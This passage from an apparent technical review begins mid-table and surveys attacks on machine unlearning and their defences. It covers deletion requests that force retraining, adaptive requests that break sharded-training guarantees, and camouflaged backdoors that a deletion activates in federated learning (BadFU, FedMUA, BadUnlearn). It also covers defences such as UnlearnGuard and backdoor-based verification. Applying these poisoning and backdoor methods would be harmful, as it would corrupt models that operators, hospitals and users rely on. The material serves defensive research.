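| 10 | 0.0001 | 93.2% | 9.32 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 95.4% | 132 | 8.15 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 92.6% | 1,640 | 512 |

An interval of 0 means that the first deletion triggers retraining. With σ = 10, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the average computation under attack from about 110 units to about 3, but lowers accuracy by 2.8 points. Adding noise is sometimes a better trade-off. At λ = 0.001, ten times as much noise lengthens the interval under attack from 0.22 to 8.15 and lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points. With very weak regularisation, though, the extra noise lowers accuracy by 4.3 points and makes every deletion trigger retraining.

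The threshold also rises in proportion to ε, so an operator could double it by raising ε from 1 to 2. That would weaken the guarantee, since probabilities could then differ by a factor of about 7.4 instead of 2.7.

Proving a tighter bound on the gradient residual might reduce retraining without reducing accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the true residual was far below even their tighter bound, so operators probably retrain more often than they need to. But nobody seems to have measured this gap for records an attacker has planted.

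### Filtering influential records

An operator could refuse to train on records with unusually large influence, since the attacker tries to make the poisoned records influential. But Marchant and colleagues point out that some honest records are naturally influential too. A filter on the threes and eights would probably remove digits in unusual handwriting, and the model would get worse at reading them.

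Using influence to schedule deletions would be safer. When a request arrives, the operator can compute the increase in β before applying the update, then carry out deletions with small increases at once and hold those with large increases for the next scheduled retraining. On Binary-MNIST, the average increase was 0.017 for ordinary records and 0.25 for planted ones. That gap is wide enough for a limit of, say, 0.1 to catch many planted records, though the published results do not show how much the two groups overlap. Honest people with unusual records would have to wait longer, but they would keep their right to deletion.

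### Batching the retraining

An operator can set the firmest limit on the computation an attacker can force by collecting deletion requests and retraining once for all of them. An operator that retrains every two weeks does so 26 times a year, however many requests it receives. In the long test on Binary-MNIST, a single retraining would have replaced about 38. Batching works for any model the operator can retrain on that schedule, including neural networks.

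Retraining on a schedule slows deletion, because a record continues to influence the model until the next retraining. The schedule therefore has to meet legal deadlines and leave enough time to test the new model before release. The GDPR normally allows one month, so two weeks between runs leaves about two weeks for training and checks. A model that takes longer to train needs another method for routine requests.

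Batching deletions is less useful against this attack when the model is given a quick update instead of being fully retrained. In the worst-case analysis by Guo and colleagues, the error bound for a batch grows with the square of its size, so deleting ten records together can use up about ten times as much of the error budget as deleting them one by one. In their experiments with batches of ten, a tighter bound grew only about linearly, so the penalty for batching was much smaller.

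Making fewer updates can also protect accuracy with other approximate methods. *AMUN* (2025) reports that its unlearning method became less effective as the number of requests grew. Without access to the retain set, the model also lost accuracy with each update. For that case, the paper recommends waiting until several requests have accumulated. An operator that has the retain set can use the wait to prepare a full retraining.

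## Keeping deletion guarantees when requests respond to the published model

Many fast deletion methods save computing time by reusing earlier work. Sharded training, for example, keeps its original random split of the data and retrains only the affected models. The proof that this is exact assumes that the requests are independent of the split. This holds if people decide to leave without looking at the model, but it can fail if they respond to something they learned from the model, because the model's behaviour depends partly on the split.

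People can request deletion in response to the published model without hostile intent. In one example from *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, security researchers publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and those people then ask for their data to be deleted.

### How requests become linked to random choices made in training

Suppose an operator assigns each of 100 records to one of two shards by tossing a coin. If a requester chooses 50 records before training and later has them deleted, each shard keeps about 25 of the other 50, as it would after full retraining. But if the requester can tell which records are in shard 1 and has all of them deleted, that shard's model has no training data left. Even though the operator handled every deletion correctly, full retraining would almost never produce this result, because it would randomly divide the remaining records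 between both shards.

Gupta and colleagues describe the exchange between operator and requester as follows.

1. The operator trains its models on the dataset D⁰ and publishes something about them, such as their weights or just their combined predictions.
2. The requester looks at everything published so far and chooses the next request, u¹.
3. The operator updates the models and publishes again.
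4. The requester chooses u² in the light of the new output, and so on. Requests can add data as well as delete it.

They call a requester nonadaptive only if it would send the same requests whatever the operator published. This is stricter than Cianfarani and Cohen's definition, which lets the requester see the original model. Seeing that model can be enough to break a guarantee, so an operator can't rely on hiding the later models.

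Let A be the training algorithm, R the unlearning algorithm, Dᵗ the dataset after t requests and sᵗ whatever the operator has stored by then. R is an (α, β, γ)-unlearning algorithm if, for every dataset, requester and round t, the following holds with probability at least 1 − γ over the sequence of requests. For every set E of models,

$$P\big(R(D^{t-1}, u^t, s^{t-1}) \in E \,\big|\, u^1, \dots, u^t\big) \le e^{\alpha}\, P\big(A(D^t) \in E\big) + \beta.$$

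The numbers α and β play the same role as ε and δ in certified removal, and γ is the probability of a request sequence for which the guarantee fails. The important addition is the condition on the left, which means that even someone who knows exactly which requests arrived must find the model about as plausible as a retrained one. Like Ginart and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues require this in one direction only, because they accept outcomes that suggest the operator did retrain.

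### An exact method that fails on 300 duplicated examples

Gupta and colleagues prove that sharded training can violate this definition even if the operator publishes only final labels. Suppose the training set has 300 different examples, each stored twice with the same label. The operator randomly assigns the 600 records to three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the label of any example in its shard and "don't know" for everything else. The ensemble returns the most common of the three answers.

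If the two copies of an example are in different shards, two models output the correct label and outvote the third. The chance of this is 2/3, so the ensemble is correct on about 200 examples. If both copies are in the same shard, two models output "don't know", and the ensemble is wrong.

The requester asks for a prediction on every example, then has both copies of the 200 correctly answered ones deleted. Each of the remaining 100 examples has both copies in one shard, and the ensemble gets all of them wrong. Full retraining would reassign the remaining 200 records to shards, after which the ensemble would get about 67 of the 100 examples right.

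The probability that retraining would put all 100 pairs together is (1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With β below 1/4, the definition could hold only if α were about 110, but a useful guarantee needs α close to 0. Handling all the deletions in one batch would not help, because the operator would still keep the old split.

Lookup tables are artificial, so Gupta and colleagues also tested a more realistic model on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST. Each shard's model returned the label of the most similar training picture, or no answer if none was similar enough. The ensemble was about 91% accurate on new pictures. After 200 or more correctly classified pictures were deleted, accuracy on the remaining training pictures fell below a chosen cutoff measurably more often than after retraining. The researchers chose the cutoff that best separated the two cases, so the statistical evidence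 is a little weaker than it looks.

### The attack on sharded neural networks

In the main experiments, the operator publishes the neural network of each shard. Networks tend to be overconfident about records they have trained on, so the requester guesses that each training record belongs to the shard whose network is most confident in the record's correct label. The requester then asks for the deletion of every record it assigned to the first half of the shards, about half the data.

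The test compares the average accuracy of the networks trained on the targeted half of the shards with that of the other networks. After full retraining on a fresh random split, the targeted half would do worse in 50% of runs, since nothing distinguishes one shard from another. A rate far from 50% therefore shows that the deletion was not exact.

Gupta and colleagues ran each version 300 times, then repeated the experiment with random noise added to the gradients during training. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the targeted shards did worse, and the ensemble's test accuracy before any deletion. The noise columns show results for the highest noise level tested.

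| Dataset | Shards | Targeted shards worse, no noise | Targeted shards worse, with noise | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 89–95% | 49–60% | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 95–99% | 49–61% | 52.1% | 42.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 82–90% | 48–59% | 87.4% | 82.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 98–100% | 50–61% | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| MNIST | 6 | 85–92% | 49–61% | 97.8% | 92.3% |
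| MNIST | 2 | 93–98% | 50–61% | 97.1% | 95.7% |

Without noise, the attack clearly works even when many of the requester's guesses are wrong. On CIFAR-10 with six shards, the requester guessed the correct shard for only 30% of records, compared with 17% by chance.

Modest noise made the attack much weaker but probably did not stop it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the noise breaks the attack, because each interval in the fourth column includes 50%. However, the middle of the interval is above 50% in all six cases, and over the 1,800 runs the targeted shards did worse about 55% of the time, roughly four standard deviations above chance. The requester's guesses also remained slightly better than chance. On CIFAR-10, the noise lowered accuracy by about 9 points.

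The experiment shows that the exactness claim is false for adaptive requests, but it does not show that one user could easily exploit this. On a service that checks identities, a requester would need about half the people in the training set to cooperate. An operator can use the guessing step to test its own system. If someone with access only to the published output can guess a record's shard better than chance, the operator should not call its deletions exact.

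### Hiding the random choices from requesters

Requests can depend on the random draws behind the models only through what the operator publishes. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose publishing only outputs that reveal very little about those draws. Let r be the m independent draws, one for each shard. The published outputs must be (ε, δ)-differentially private in r, so that changing any one draw changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. Differential privacy normally protects training records, but here it protects only the random draws, so the outputs could still reveal a lot about the data.

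If a method satisfies (α, β, γ) for nonadaptive requesters, it then satisfies (α′, β′, γ′) for adaptive ones, where

$$\alpha' = \alpha + \epsilon^*, \qquad \beta' = e^{\epsilon^*}\beta + \sqrt{\delta^*}, \qquad \gamma' = \gamma + \sqrt{\delta^*},$$

$$\epsilon^* = O\!\left(\epsilon^2 m + m\sqrt{\delta/\epsilon}\right), \qquad \delta^* = e^{-\epsilon^2 m} + O\!\left(m\sqrt{\delta/\epsilon}\right).$$

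The proof has four steps.

1. The requester computes its requests from the published outputs, so the requests are also differentially private in r. Processing a private output can't make it less private.
2. Differential privacy limits how much the requests can reveal about r. Except with probability δ*, learning the requests multiplies the probability of the actual value of r by at most e^(ε*).
3. It follows that for all but a share √δ* of request sequences, the probability of any set of values of r is at most e^(ε*) times its original probability, plus √δ*.
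4. If r still had its original distribution, the requests might as well have been fixed in advance, and the nonadaptive guarantee would apply. Combining this with step 3 gives the result.

The shards must be drawn independently. In ordinary sharded training they are not, because a record in shard 1 cannot also be in shard 2. The adaptive version therefore draws each shard separately, which means that one request sometimes requires retraining several shards.

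Gupta and colleagues warn that the constants in the theorem are so large that it gives no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. The guarantee would be weak even without large constants. For an exact method with α = β = γ = 0, ignoring every term that contains δ, ε²m has to be about 13.8 to bring β′ and γ′ down to 0.001. But α′ also grows with ε²m, so if the hidden constant were only 1, α′ would be 13.8 too, and a model could be a million times more likely after unlearning than after retraining. A smaller ε²m improves α′ but makes β′ and γ′ worse.

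### How many predictions the operator can publish

If each published prediction is ε_p-differentially private, the number that the operator can publish within a total budget of (ε, δ) is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\epsilon^2}{8\,\epsilon_p^2 \ln(1/\delta)} \right\rfloor.$$

With ε = 0.5, ε_p = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this allows 2,261 predictions. A service that answers a million queries a day would use them up in just over three minutes.

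In the paper's main text, the operator retrains from scratch every time the limit is passed, but the detailed procedure checks the limit only when a deletion request arrives. Checking then is enough, because a model trained with fresh random draws does not depend on the earlier predictions. But on a busy service, the operator would fully retrain for practically every deletion, so sharding would save almost no computation. An attacker could produce the same effect on a quiet service by sending 2,262 queries before each deletion request. Limiting queries per account makes this harder, as does storing answers and reusing them for repeated queries, since a repeated answer reveals nothing new.

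The predictions also have to be useful. One method that Gupta and colleagues suggest, the exponential mechanism, picks each label with a probability proportional to e^(ε_p v/2), where v is the number of shards that voted for it. Suppose there are two labels and all 20 shards agree. With ε_p = 0.001, the service would give the agreed label barely more than 50% of the time. To give it 99% of the time, the operator would need about 9,200 agreeing shards. Other ways of combining the votes may do better, but a service with a few dozen shards can't expect this scheme to keep a proven guarantee while answering heavy traffic accurately.

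### Methods that already withstand adaptive requests

The problem arises only if random choices from training affect the model after a deletion. Gupta and colleagues list several kinds of method that avoid this:

- **Deterministic methods.** They make no random choices that a request could depend on.
- **Fresh noise after each request.** For strongly convex losses, the operator can calculate weights close to the best ones for the remaining data and then add new noise before publishing. *Remember What You Want to Forget* and some of the algorithms in *Descent-to-Delete* work this way.
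- **Pretraining on permanent data.** Only a convex final stage of training uses data that people can have deleted.

Full retraining is also safe if the operator makes all the random choices again, including how the data is split into shards, if shards are used. Ordinary sharded training and another algorithm in *Descent-to-Delete* are not safe, because their proofs rely on randomness from the original training.

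Gupta and colleagues also count the certified removal of Guo and colleagues among the safe methods. This looks wrong for the algorithm in the previous section, which draws its noise b before training and keeps it until the next full retraining. A requester who knows the training data can calculate b from the published weights, because the gradient of the training objective is zero at those weights. The requester could then delete record A if the first number in b is positive and record B if it is negative. If A was deleted, the first number must be positive, whereas fresh noise would make it positive only half the time. The requester could make this difference much larger by using more numbers from b to choose among more records. An operator that publishes its weights should not assume that this method withstands adaptive requests.

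### Deleted records that leak even after perfect retraining

In *Forget Unlearning*, Rishav Chourasia and Neil Shah argue that full retraining, the standard used so far, is inadequate when requests are adaptive. They construct an example that satisfies Gupta and colleagues' definition perfectly, with all of the definition's parameters at zero, but still reveals a deleted record.

In the example, an operator publishes the median of its data and recalculates it after every change. Suppose five people have given their salaries, in thousands of euros: 20, 30, 41, 60 and 70. The published median is 41, which is Alice's salary. The people who earn 20 and 70 then ask to correct their entries to 41, and Alice has her record deleted. This leaves 30, 41, 41 and 60, so the median is still 41. Someone who sees only this final median, but knows that the other two copied the earlier one, learns Alice's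 salary even though her record has been deleted.

The operator has made no mistake, since recomputing from the four remaining entries gives the same number. On a larger dataset, the requester replaces random entries with the published median and succeeds once they have replaced at least one entry below it and one above it. With nine replacements before the deletion, the success probability is provably at least 99.2%.

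The same thing can happen without any false entries. If a model reveals that one person belongs to a group, other members of the group may ask for their data to be deleted too. A later model that is noticeably worse for this group then suggests that the deleted person belonged to it.

### Information kept in secret

Chourasia and Shah raise a second problem, which doesn't depend on adaptive requests. Many definitions compare a single published output with the result of retraining. An operator that stores information about deleted records could leak a tiny amount of it with each output and still pass this comparison every time.

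For example, suppose an operator regularly publishes the number of smokers in a dataset, plus Laplace noise (a common kind in differential privacy) with a standard deviation of about 14. After a man deletes his record, the operator secretly keeps adding 1 to the count if he was a smoker. Each published figure changes the odds that he smoked by at most about 10%. But the average of 10,000 figures has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so anyone who knows the rest of the data can tell whether the operator is still adding the 1.

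(In the example printed in the paper, the secret amount shrinks with every update. It shrinks so fast that an observer never becomes certain, however many figures the operator publishes, so the constant amount used here makes the point better.)

Stored information is dangerous only if it still depends on the deleted records. Chourasia and Shah therefore state too broad a rule when they conclude that operators can't trust methods that rely on secret stored states, such as those of Gupta and colleagues and *Descent-to-Delete*. In sharded training with nonadaptive requests, for example, the operator removes the record from its shard and discards everything trained on that record. Operators do need to check every file they keep, including saved weights, caches and logs, for dependence on deleted records.

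### Protecting the records that remain

Chourasia and Shah propose a different standard. The model after a deletion must be close to the output of some process, not necessarily retraining, that never saw the deleted record or any request influenced by it. They measure closeness by Rényi divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If the divergence is at most ε, an observer who sees the later models and guesses whether the deleted record was in the data has an advantage of at most √(2ε). The advantage is the probability that the observer says "yes" when the record was there, minus the probability that they say "yes" when a different record was in its place.

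To meet this standard, the operator has to stop the published models from revealing much about anyone still in the dataset, because other people could otherwise react to what they learn. The main theorem combines two guarantees. Suppose a method satisfies the standard with a bound ε_dd when requests are nonadaptive, and is also differentially private for the remaining records with a bound ε_dp. For requesters who have seen p published models, the bound is then

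$$\epsilon_{dd} + p\,\epsilon_{dp}.$$

If both bounds are 0.01, the observer's advantage is at most 0.14 with nonadaptive requests. For a requester who has seen a year of monthly models, the total is 0.13 and the limit on the advantage rises to 0.51. The operator can lower this limit by publishing fewer models or adding more noise.

The proof compares two runs of the service, one with the target record and one with a different record in its place. Differential privacy keeps the published models similar in both runs, so the requests are similar too. The nonadaptive guarantee covers the remaining difference.

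Chourasia and Shah also show that deletion guarantees against adaptive requesters require some privacy for the remaining records. If an attacker can detect a record in the first model with an advantage above 0.3, and can do the same with a different record after a deletion, then an adaptive requester can make the later model leak the deleted record with an advantage above 0.09. The requester tests the first model for the target record, then replaces every other record with one of two prepared datasets, depending on the result. An attacker can tell from the later model which dataset was used, and so learn the test's result. No real requester could replace everyone else's data, so the proof is little help in estimating how much an ordinary service leaks.

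Their own deletion method is noisy gradient descent. The operator adds noise at every training step, and after a deletion it continues for some more noisy steps on the updated data. The noise protects the records still in use and also gradually erases the deleted ones. For regularised convex losses, the number of extra steps needed for deletion is at least

$$4\kappa \ln\frac{\epsilon_{dp}}{\epsilon_{dd}},$$

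where κ compares the largest possible curvature of the training objective with the smallest. With κ = 25 and an ε_dd ten times smaller than ε_dp, that is about 230 steps. This number doesn't depend on how many records the request covers, although keeping the model accurate may take more steps for large requests.

The paper proves a similar result for non-convex losses, but there the permitted step size shrinks in proportion to the number of weights. A network with ten million weights would need a huge number of very small steps, so the method is unlikely to be practical for large models. The paper includes no experiments.

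### Control over data instead of secrecy

In the salary example, 41 stays in the data because other people entered it. Whether the operator has failed Alice depends on what deletion is meant to achieve. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two aims of deletion.

Deletion as confidentiality, which Garg and colleagues formalised in 2020, requires that nobody else be able to tell whether Alice deleted her data or never used the service. This suits private file storage but rules out a public bulletin board, where everyone can read her posts before she deletes them. Deletion as control requires that the service's later behaviour and stored information not depend on Alice's data, except through effects the data has already had on other people. For example, if Bob has republished one of her posts, his copy can stay.

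Cohen and colleagues make this precise by comparing two runs. In the real run, the service deals with Alice and with everyone else until it has processed her deletion. Let R be the random bits it used. In the imagined run, Alice is absent, and everyone else sends exactly the same messages as before. The service satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if someone could choose random bits R′ for the imagined run such that

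- R′ has nearly the same distribution as R, within (ε, δ), and
- the service ends up in exactly the same state as in the real run, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The condition must hold for everything Alice and the others might do, including adaptive requests. The salary service can meet it if it stores its entries in a way that leaves no trace of deleted ones. Without Alice, and with the same two corrections, its data would be 30, 41, 41 and 60, the same as in the real run. Chourasia and Shah would still reject this service, because an observer can infer Alice's salary.

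Control is easier for an operator to achieve than secrecy, because the operator has little influence over what other people do with information they have already seen. But if the data is sensitive, the people who ask to delete it may well expect secrecy. The operator then has to limit what its models reveal before anyone asks for deletion.

Cohen and colleagues also show that differential privacy can make later updates unnecessary. An operator can train a model with differential privacy, delete the whole dataset and then ignore all deletion requests. This satisfies deletion as control because no single person had much influence on the model. With a stricter kind of privacy that also protects its internal state over time, the operator can keep updating a model with new data. In both cases, accuracy doesn't depend on how many people have their data deleted.

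Such an operator would also be safe from many of the attacks in earlier sections. Deleting camouflage data can't activate a backdoor if the model doesn't change, and nobody can force retraining. But the noise reduces accuracy, and the guarantee covers only one person at a time. For a group of 50 people, an ε of 0.1 grows to 5, and probabilities may differ by a factor of up to about 148, so the model could still reflect what the group contributed.

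A regulator also might not accept a service that ignores deletion requests. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to follow any particular law. Strong differential privacy might help an operator show that its model passes the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity, but weak parameters would not.

### Reading a claimed guarantee

Cianfarani and Cohen wrote in 2026 that several later papers had refined and strengthened the results of Gupta and colleagues, but that nonadaptive definitions remained popular. An operator therefore can't assume that a method sold as "exact" or "certified" covers deletion requests made in response to the model. The operator should ask which random choices are kept after a deletion, what the published outputs reveal about them, and whether the proof allows requests to depend on those outputs. Gupta and colleagues recommend that any company offering such a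 guarantee publish its parameter values, because an advertised guarantee sounds just as reassuring with a very large α as with one close to 0.

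## Handling deletion requests in federated learning

Most of the checks described so far assume that the operator holds the training data, which isn't the case in federated learning. Each participant, called a client, trains on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into one model. Hospitals can build a diagnostic model together this way without sharing patient records. A client can also be a single phone in a network of thousands or millions.

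### How data enters the model and how the server removes it

Training runs in rounds.

1. The server sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data and works out how the weights should change.
3. The clients send these changes, called updates, to the server, which averages them and gives more weight to clients with more data.

If wᵗ stands for the weights in round t, g_k for the update from client k, p_k for that client's share of the data and η for the step size, the new weights are

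$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta \sum_k p_k\, g_k^t.$$

Each round starts from the previous model, so after the first round every update depends slightly on every other client's data. This makes a client's contribution hard to isolate. There are several ways to remove it:

- **Retraining.** The server starts again, and all the remaining clients have to train again too.
- **Replaying.** FedEraser reuses updates saved during training and has the remaining clients correct some of them. FedRecover estimates most of the corrected updates on the server.
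- **Subtracting.** The server subtracts a client's past updates from the model and then repairs the lost accuracy. In a variant called FedU, the client estimates the influence of its deleted records and subtracts that from its own update.
- **Rolling back.** SIFU, a certified method, returns to a point in training at which the client still had little influence, adds noise, and trains for a few more rounds.

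Retraining takes far longer than the alternatives. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, *FedCARE* (2026) reports 8,587 seconds for retraining and 301 seconds for its own method, with almost the same accuracy on the remaining data. These times appear to be for removing a class of images, not a client.

Fast unlearning methods can leave much of a backdoor in place. In a test in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026), one malicious client planted a backdoor with an attack success rate of 84%. The fast method took 4 seconds and reduced the rate only to 71%, while the reference method took 31 minutes and reduced it to 10%. Other fast methods do better. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report success rates near zero with a method that stores only a short window of the malicious clients' updates. An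 operator can't measure the success rate of a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know, so it should test its unlearning method in advance on a backdoor it has planted itself.

### What the server cannot check

If a patient asks a hospital to delete her scan, the hospital removes the file and asks the server to start unlearning. The server can confirm that the request came from the hospital, but it can't look up the scan, inspect its label or see whether the hospital trained on it. The membership check that Liu and colleagues recommend against altered requests therefore doesn't work here.

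The hospital could register a hash of every file before training. This would prevent it from naming an unregistered file, but the server still couldn't tell whether the hospital had used the registered files to compute its updates. In the commentary *Does ‘federated unlearning’ in AI improve data privacy*, Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald (2026) note that few safeguards exist to verify whether an unlearning request is legitimate. They also warn that repeated requests could slowly degrade a model, though they give no measurements.

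### Backdoors released by a client's request

*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts camouflaged poisoning to federated learning. The malicious client makes camouflage samples without using the model, as in *ReVeil*, and requests their deletion after training. While the camouflage is in place, averaging with honest clients' updates weakens the backdoor further.

One of the five clients in the experiments was malicious. It held most of the pictures in the class it wanted the model to output, and it put the trigger on about 1.7% of all training pictures. The table shows the attack success rate.

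| Dataset and network | Before deletion | After full retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 24.1% | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.9% | 92.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 99.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.3% | 91.0% | 49.2% |

The backdoor was weaker after unlearning with FedEraser, probably because FedEraser left some of the camouflage's influence in the model. Certified unlearning didn't prevent the attack either. With SIFU, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 14.7% to 85.6%.

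A drop in accuracy is a misleading sign of an attack here. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.7 points after the attacker's deletion, but by 3.6 points after an honest client's.

The attack is harder to hide when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor already worked 39.6% of the time before deletion with equal amounts of camouflage and poison, and 26.8% of the time with twice as much camouflage. The experiments also used only five clients. Lu and colleagues concede that the attack would need stronger poisoning methods in a large network of phones, where the attacker would take part in fewer rounds and face more honest updates.

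In federated learning, leaving out everything a requester contributed would mean retraining without that client. The server can easily do this because it can identify which client sent each update, though the paper doesn't test this approach. But when the clients are hospitals, each forwards requests from its patients, and the others can't expel a hospital whenever one of its patients withdraws.

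### Requests that change the decision about one person

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several banks that train a credit model together. One bank wants the model to give a rival's customer a low rating. It estimates which of its own records most help the model rate this customer correctly, and keeps those that share a label. It then moves the features of these records closer to the customer's and asks for the altered versions to be unlearned. This removes more of what the model had learned about similar people than an honest deletion would.

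The paper calls this a black-box attack, but calculating a record's influence requires the model's gradients. A client can usually get these, because the server sends it the model in every round.

Two of the 20 clients were malicious in the tests with FedEraser, and two of 10 in the tests with KNOT, a method that retrains clients in clusters. The altered records made up 0.3% of the data, which apparently means the attackers' own data. The next table shows how often the model misclassified the target, averaged over both unlearning methods and several ways of combining updates. The last column is for ordinary unlearning with evenly distributed data.

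| Dataset | Attack, evenly distributed data | Attack, unevenly distributed data | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 91% | 70% | 8% |
| MNIST | 84% | 49% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 84% | 4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The attack succeeded 55% of the time on real credit records, but the model was only about 56% accurate to begin with, so this is weak evidence about a working credit system.

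The attack gets weaker as the number of honest clients grows. With a single attacker among 20 clients, it succeeded over 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on MNIST. For four attackers, Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of about 80%, which is hard to reconcile with the 89% they report for two.

### Clients that sabotage the unlearning rounds

A server may also use unlearning to remove the effects of an attack. It identifies the malicious clients, excludes them, and rebuilds the model with the others. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail if some malicious clients escaped detection by behaving well during training. In the paper's attack, BadUnlearn, these clients send updates during the unlearning rounds that move the rebuilt model back towards the poisoned one.

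The main test had 100 clients, 20 of which poisoned the training. The server excluded those 20, but 16 of the other 80 attacked the unlearning. With plain averaging, the poisoned model misclassified 23% of MNIST test digits. The model rebuilt by FedRecover, which was meant to repair the damage, misclassified 24%, compared with 5% after retraining without the 20 excluded clients. In a separate backdoor test, the attack success rate after FedRecover was still 98%.

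The attackers needed little information. When they knew only their own updates and not how the server combined updates, the error was still 22%. It rose to 89% when half of the clients in the unlearning rounds were malicious.

### Combining updates robustly and limiting their size

The server can't check the clients' data, so it has to check their updates. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. Suppose five clients propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9 to the same weight. The average is 2.64, which mostly reflects the last client. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another rule, Krum, uses only the update that is closest to the others.

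These rules can work well against ordinary backdoors. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a backdoor planted by 20 of 100 clients worked 99% of the time with plain averaging and 1% of the time with the median or trimmed mean. Against *BadFU*, the rules reduced the success rate to between 1% and 7% before the deletion, which made the backdoor harder to notice, but the rate was 77% to 96% afterwards. With only five clients holding very different data, honest updates also differ a lot, so there is no clear majority for a malicious update to stand out from.

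Lu and colleagues describe the robust rules as training defences, and it is unclear whether the server also used them during unlearning. Using them at that stage would be worth testing, because when the server retrains after the deletion, the attacker trains on poison without camouflage, so its updates should resemble those in an ordinary backdoor attack.

Robust aggregation did little against *FedMUA*, which succeeded 75% to 95% of the time under all three aggregation rules with evenly distributed data. But Chen and colleagues noticed that the malicious clients' updates were unusually large in the first rounds. Their defence measures the length of each update and multiplies those above the upper quartile by 0.1. This reduced the average success rate to 35% on the shopping records, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training left the rate at about 65%, even when 90% of the training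 samples were adversarial.

Taken literally, the quartile rule would flag about a quarter of the clients in every round even if all were honest. A small hospital with unusual patients could then lose most of its influence on the model. A limit based on how much honest updates normally vary would be fairer. Attackers who know the limit could also stay below it and spread the change over more rounds. The paper doesn't appear to test this.

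An operator with a little clean data can test each client's model directly. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) applies gradient ascent to each client's model on a few clean, labelled images and looks for clients whose loss responds differently. With ten images, this reduced the average success rate of six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-100 to 0.53%. Camouflage might hide a client's backdoor from this test too, so the operator should repeat the test in the rounds after a deletion.

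Scanning only the combined model after every deletion may be less reliable in federated learning than in central training. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged a class in a clean model and missed an ordinary backdoor with no camouflage.

### Estimating what an honest client would have sent

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called UnlearnGuard, which relies less on what clients send during unlearning. The server stores every model and update from the original training. While it rebuilds the model, it estimates each remaining client's update from the stored one. If g̃ is the stored update, w̃ the stored model from the same round, w the rebuilt model and H the curvature of the client's loss, the estimate is

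$$\bar g = \tilde g + H\,(w - \tilde w).$$

Suppose a model has one weight, and the client's stored update was 2.0 when the weight was 5. If the curvature is 0.5 and the weight is now 4, the estimated update is 2.0 + 0.5 × (4 − 5) = 1.5. For real models, the server approximates the curvature from recent changes in models and updates.

The distance version of UnlearnGuard accepts an estimate if it is no further from the client's recent stored updates than those updates are from each other. For example, stored values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 differ by at most 0.3. An estimate of 1.1 passes because it is within 0.2 of each of them. An estimate of 1.6 fails, so the server requests a real update from the client. The direction version compares the directions of updates and rescales accepted estimates to a typical length.

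The table shows the share of MNIST test digits misclassified when malicious clients attacked both training and unlearning. In the retraining column, they did not attack the retraining.

| Rule for combining updates | Poisoned model | Retraining | FedRecover | UnlearnGuard, distance | UnlearnGuard, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 23% | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 41% | 7% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
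| Trimmed mean | 20% | 6% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

UnlearnGuard also kept the backdoor's success rate at 1% or less, and it worked about as well against attackers who knew its filtering rule.

The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes the method as converging towards the result of retraining, but the proof requires strongly convex losses, which rules out ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that the server found every malicious client during the original training. BadUnlearn relies on clients that the server missed, so the proof doesn't cover the attack that the method is meant to stop.

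The direction rule as printed also has a problem. It accepts an estimate if its highest similarity to a stored update is no greater than the highest similarity between two stored updates. The formula allows those two stored updates to come from the same round, in which case their similarity is 1 and every estimate passes. If the code does the same, the server never asks clients for real updates after the first five rounds. That would explain why malicious clients had so little effect, but nothing would catch bad estimates.

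The experiments used only MNIST, and the stored history took up to 200 GB. Storage grows with the number of weights, clients and rounds. With 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, the history for a model with ten million weights would take about 8 terabytes at four bytes per number.

### When the server is dishonest

A dishonest server can ignore a deletion request and keep using the old model, or it can delete the data and later add it back. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a server that adds the data back through a fake user. No one can tell from the weights alone whether a deletion took place, so the paper requires a cryptographic proof that the server produced the updated model from the updated dataset by an agreed procedure. The proofs must also cover every later update, or the server could add the data back after passing the check.

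Clients can gather weaker evidence by marking their data. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), users plant private backdoors in their own records and, after asking for deletion, test whether the backdoors still work. Suppose a marked input produces the chosen label 90% of the time if the server kept the data and 10% of the time if it didn't. A user who tries five independent inputs and suspects cheating if at least three produce the label will be wrong less than 1% of the time in either case. The method still worked well, though slightly less accurately, when the server used a backdoor defence to avoid detection.

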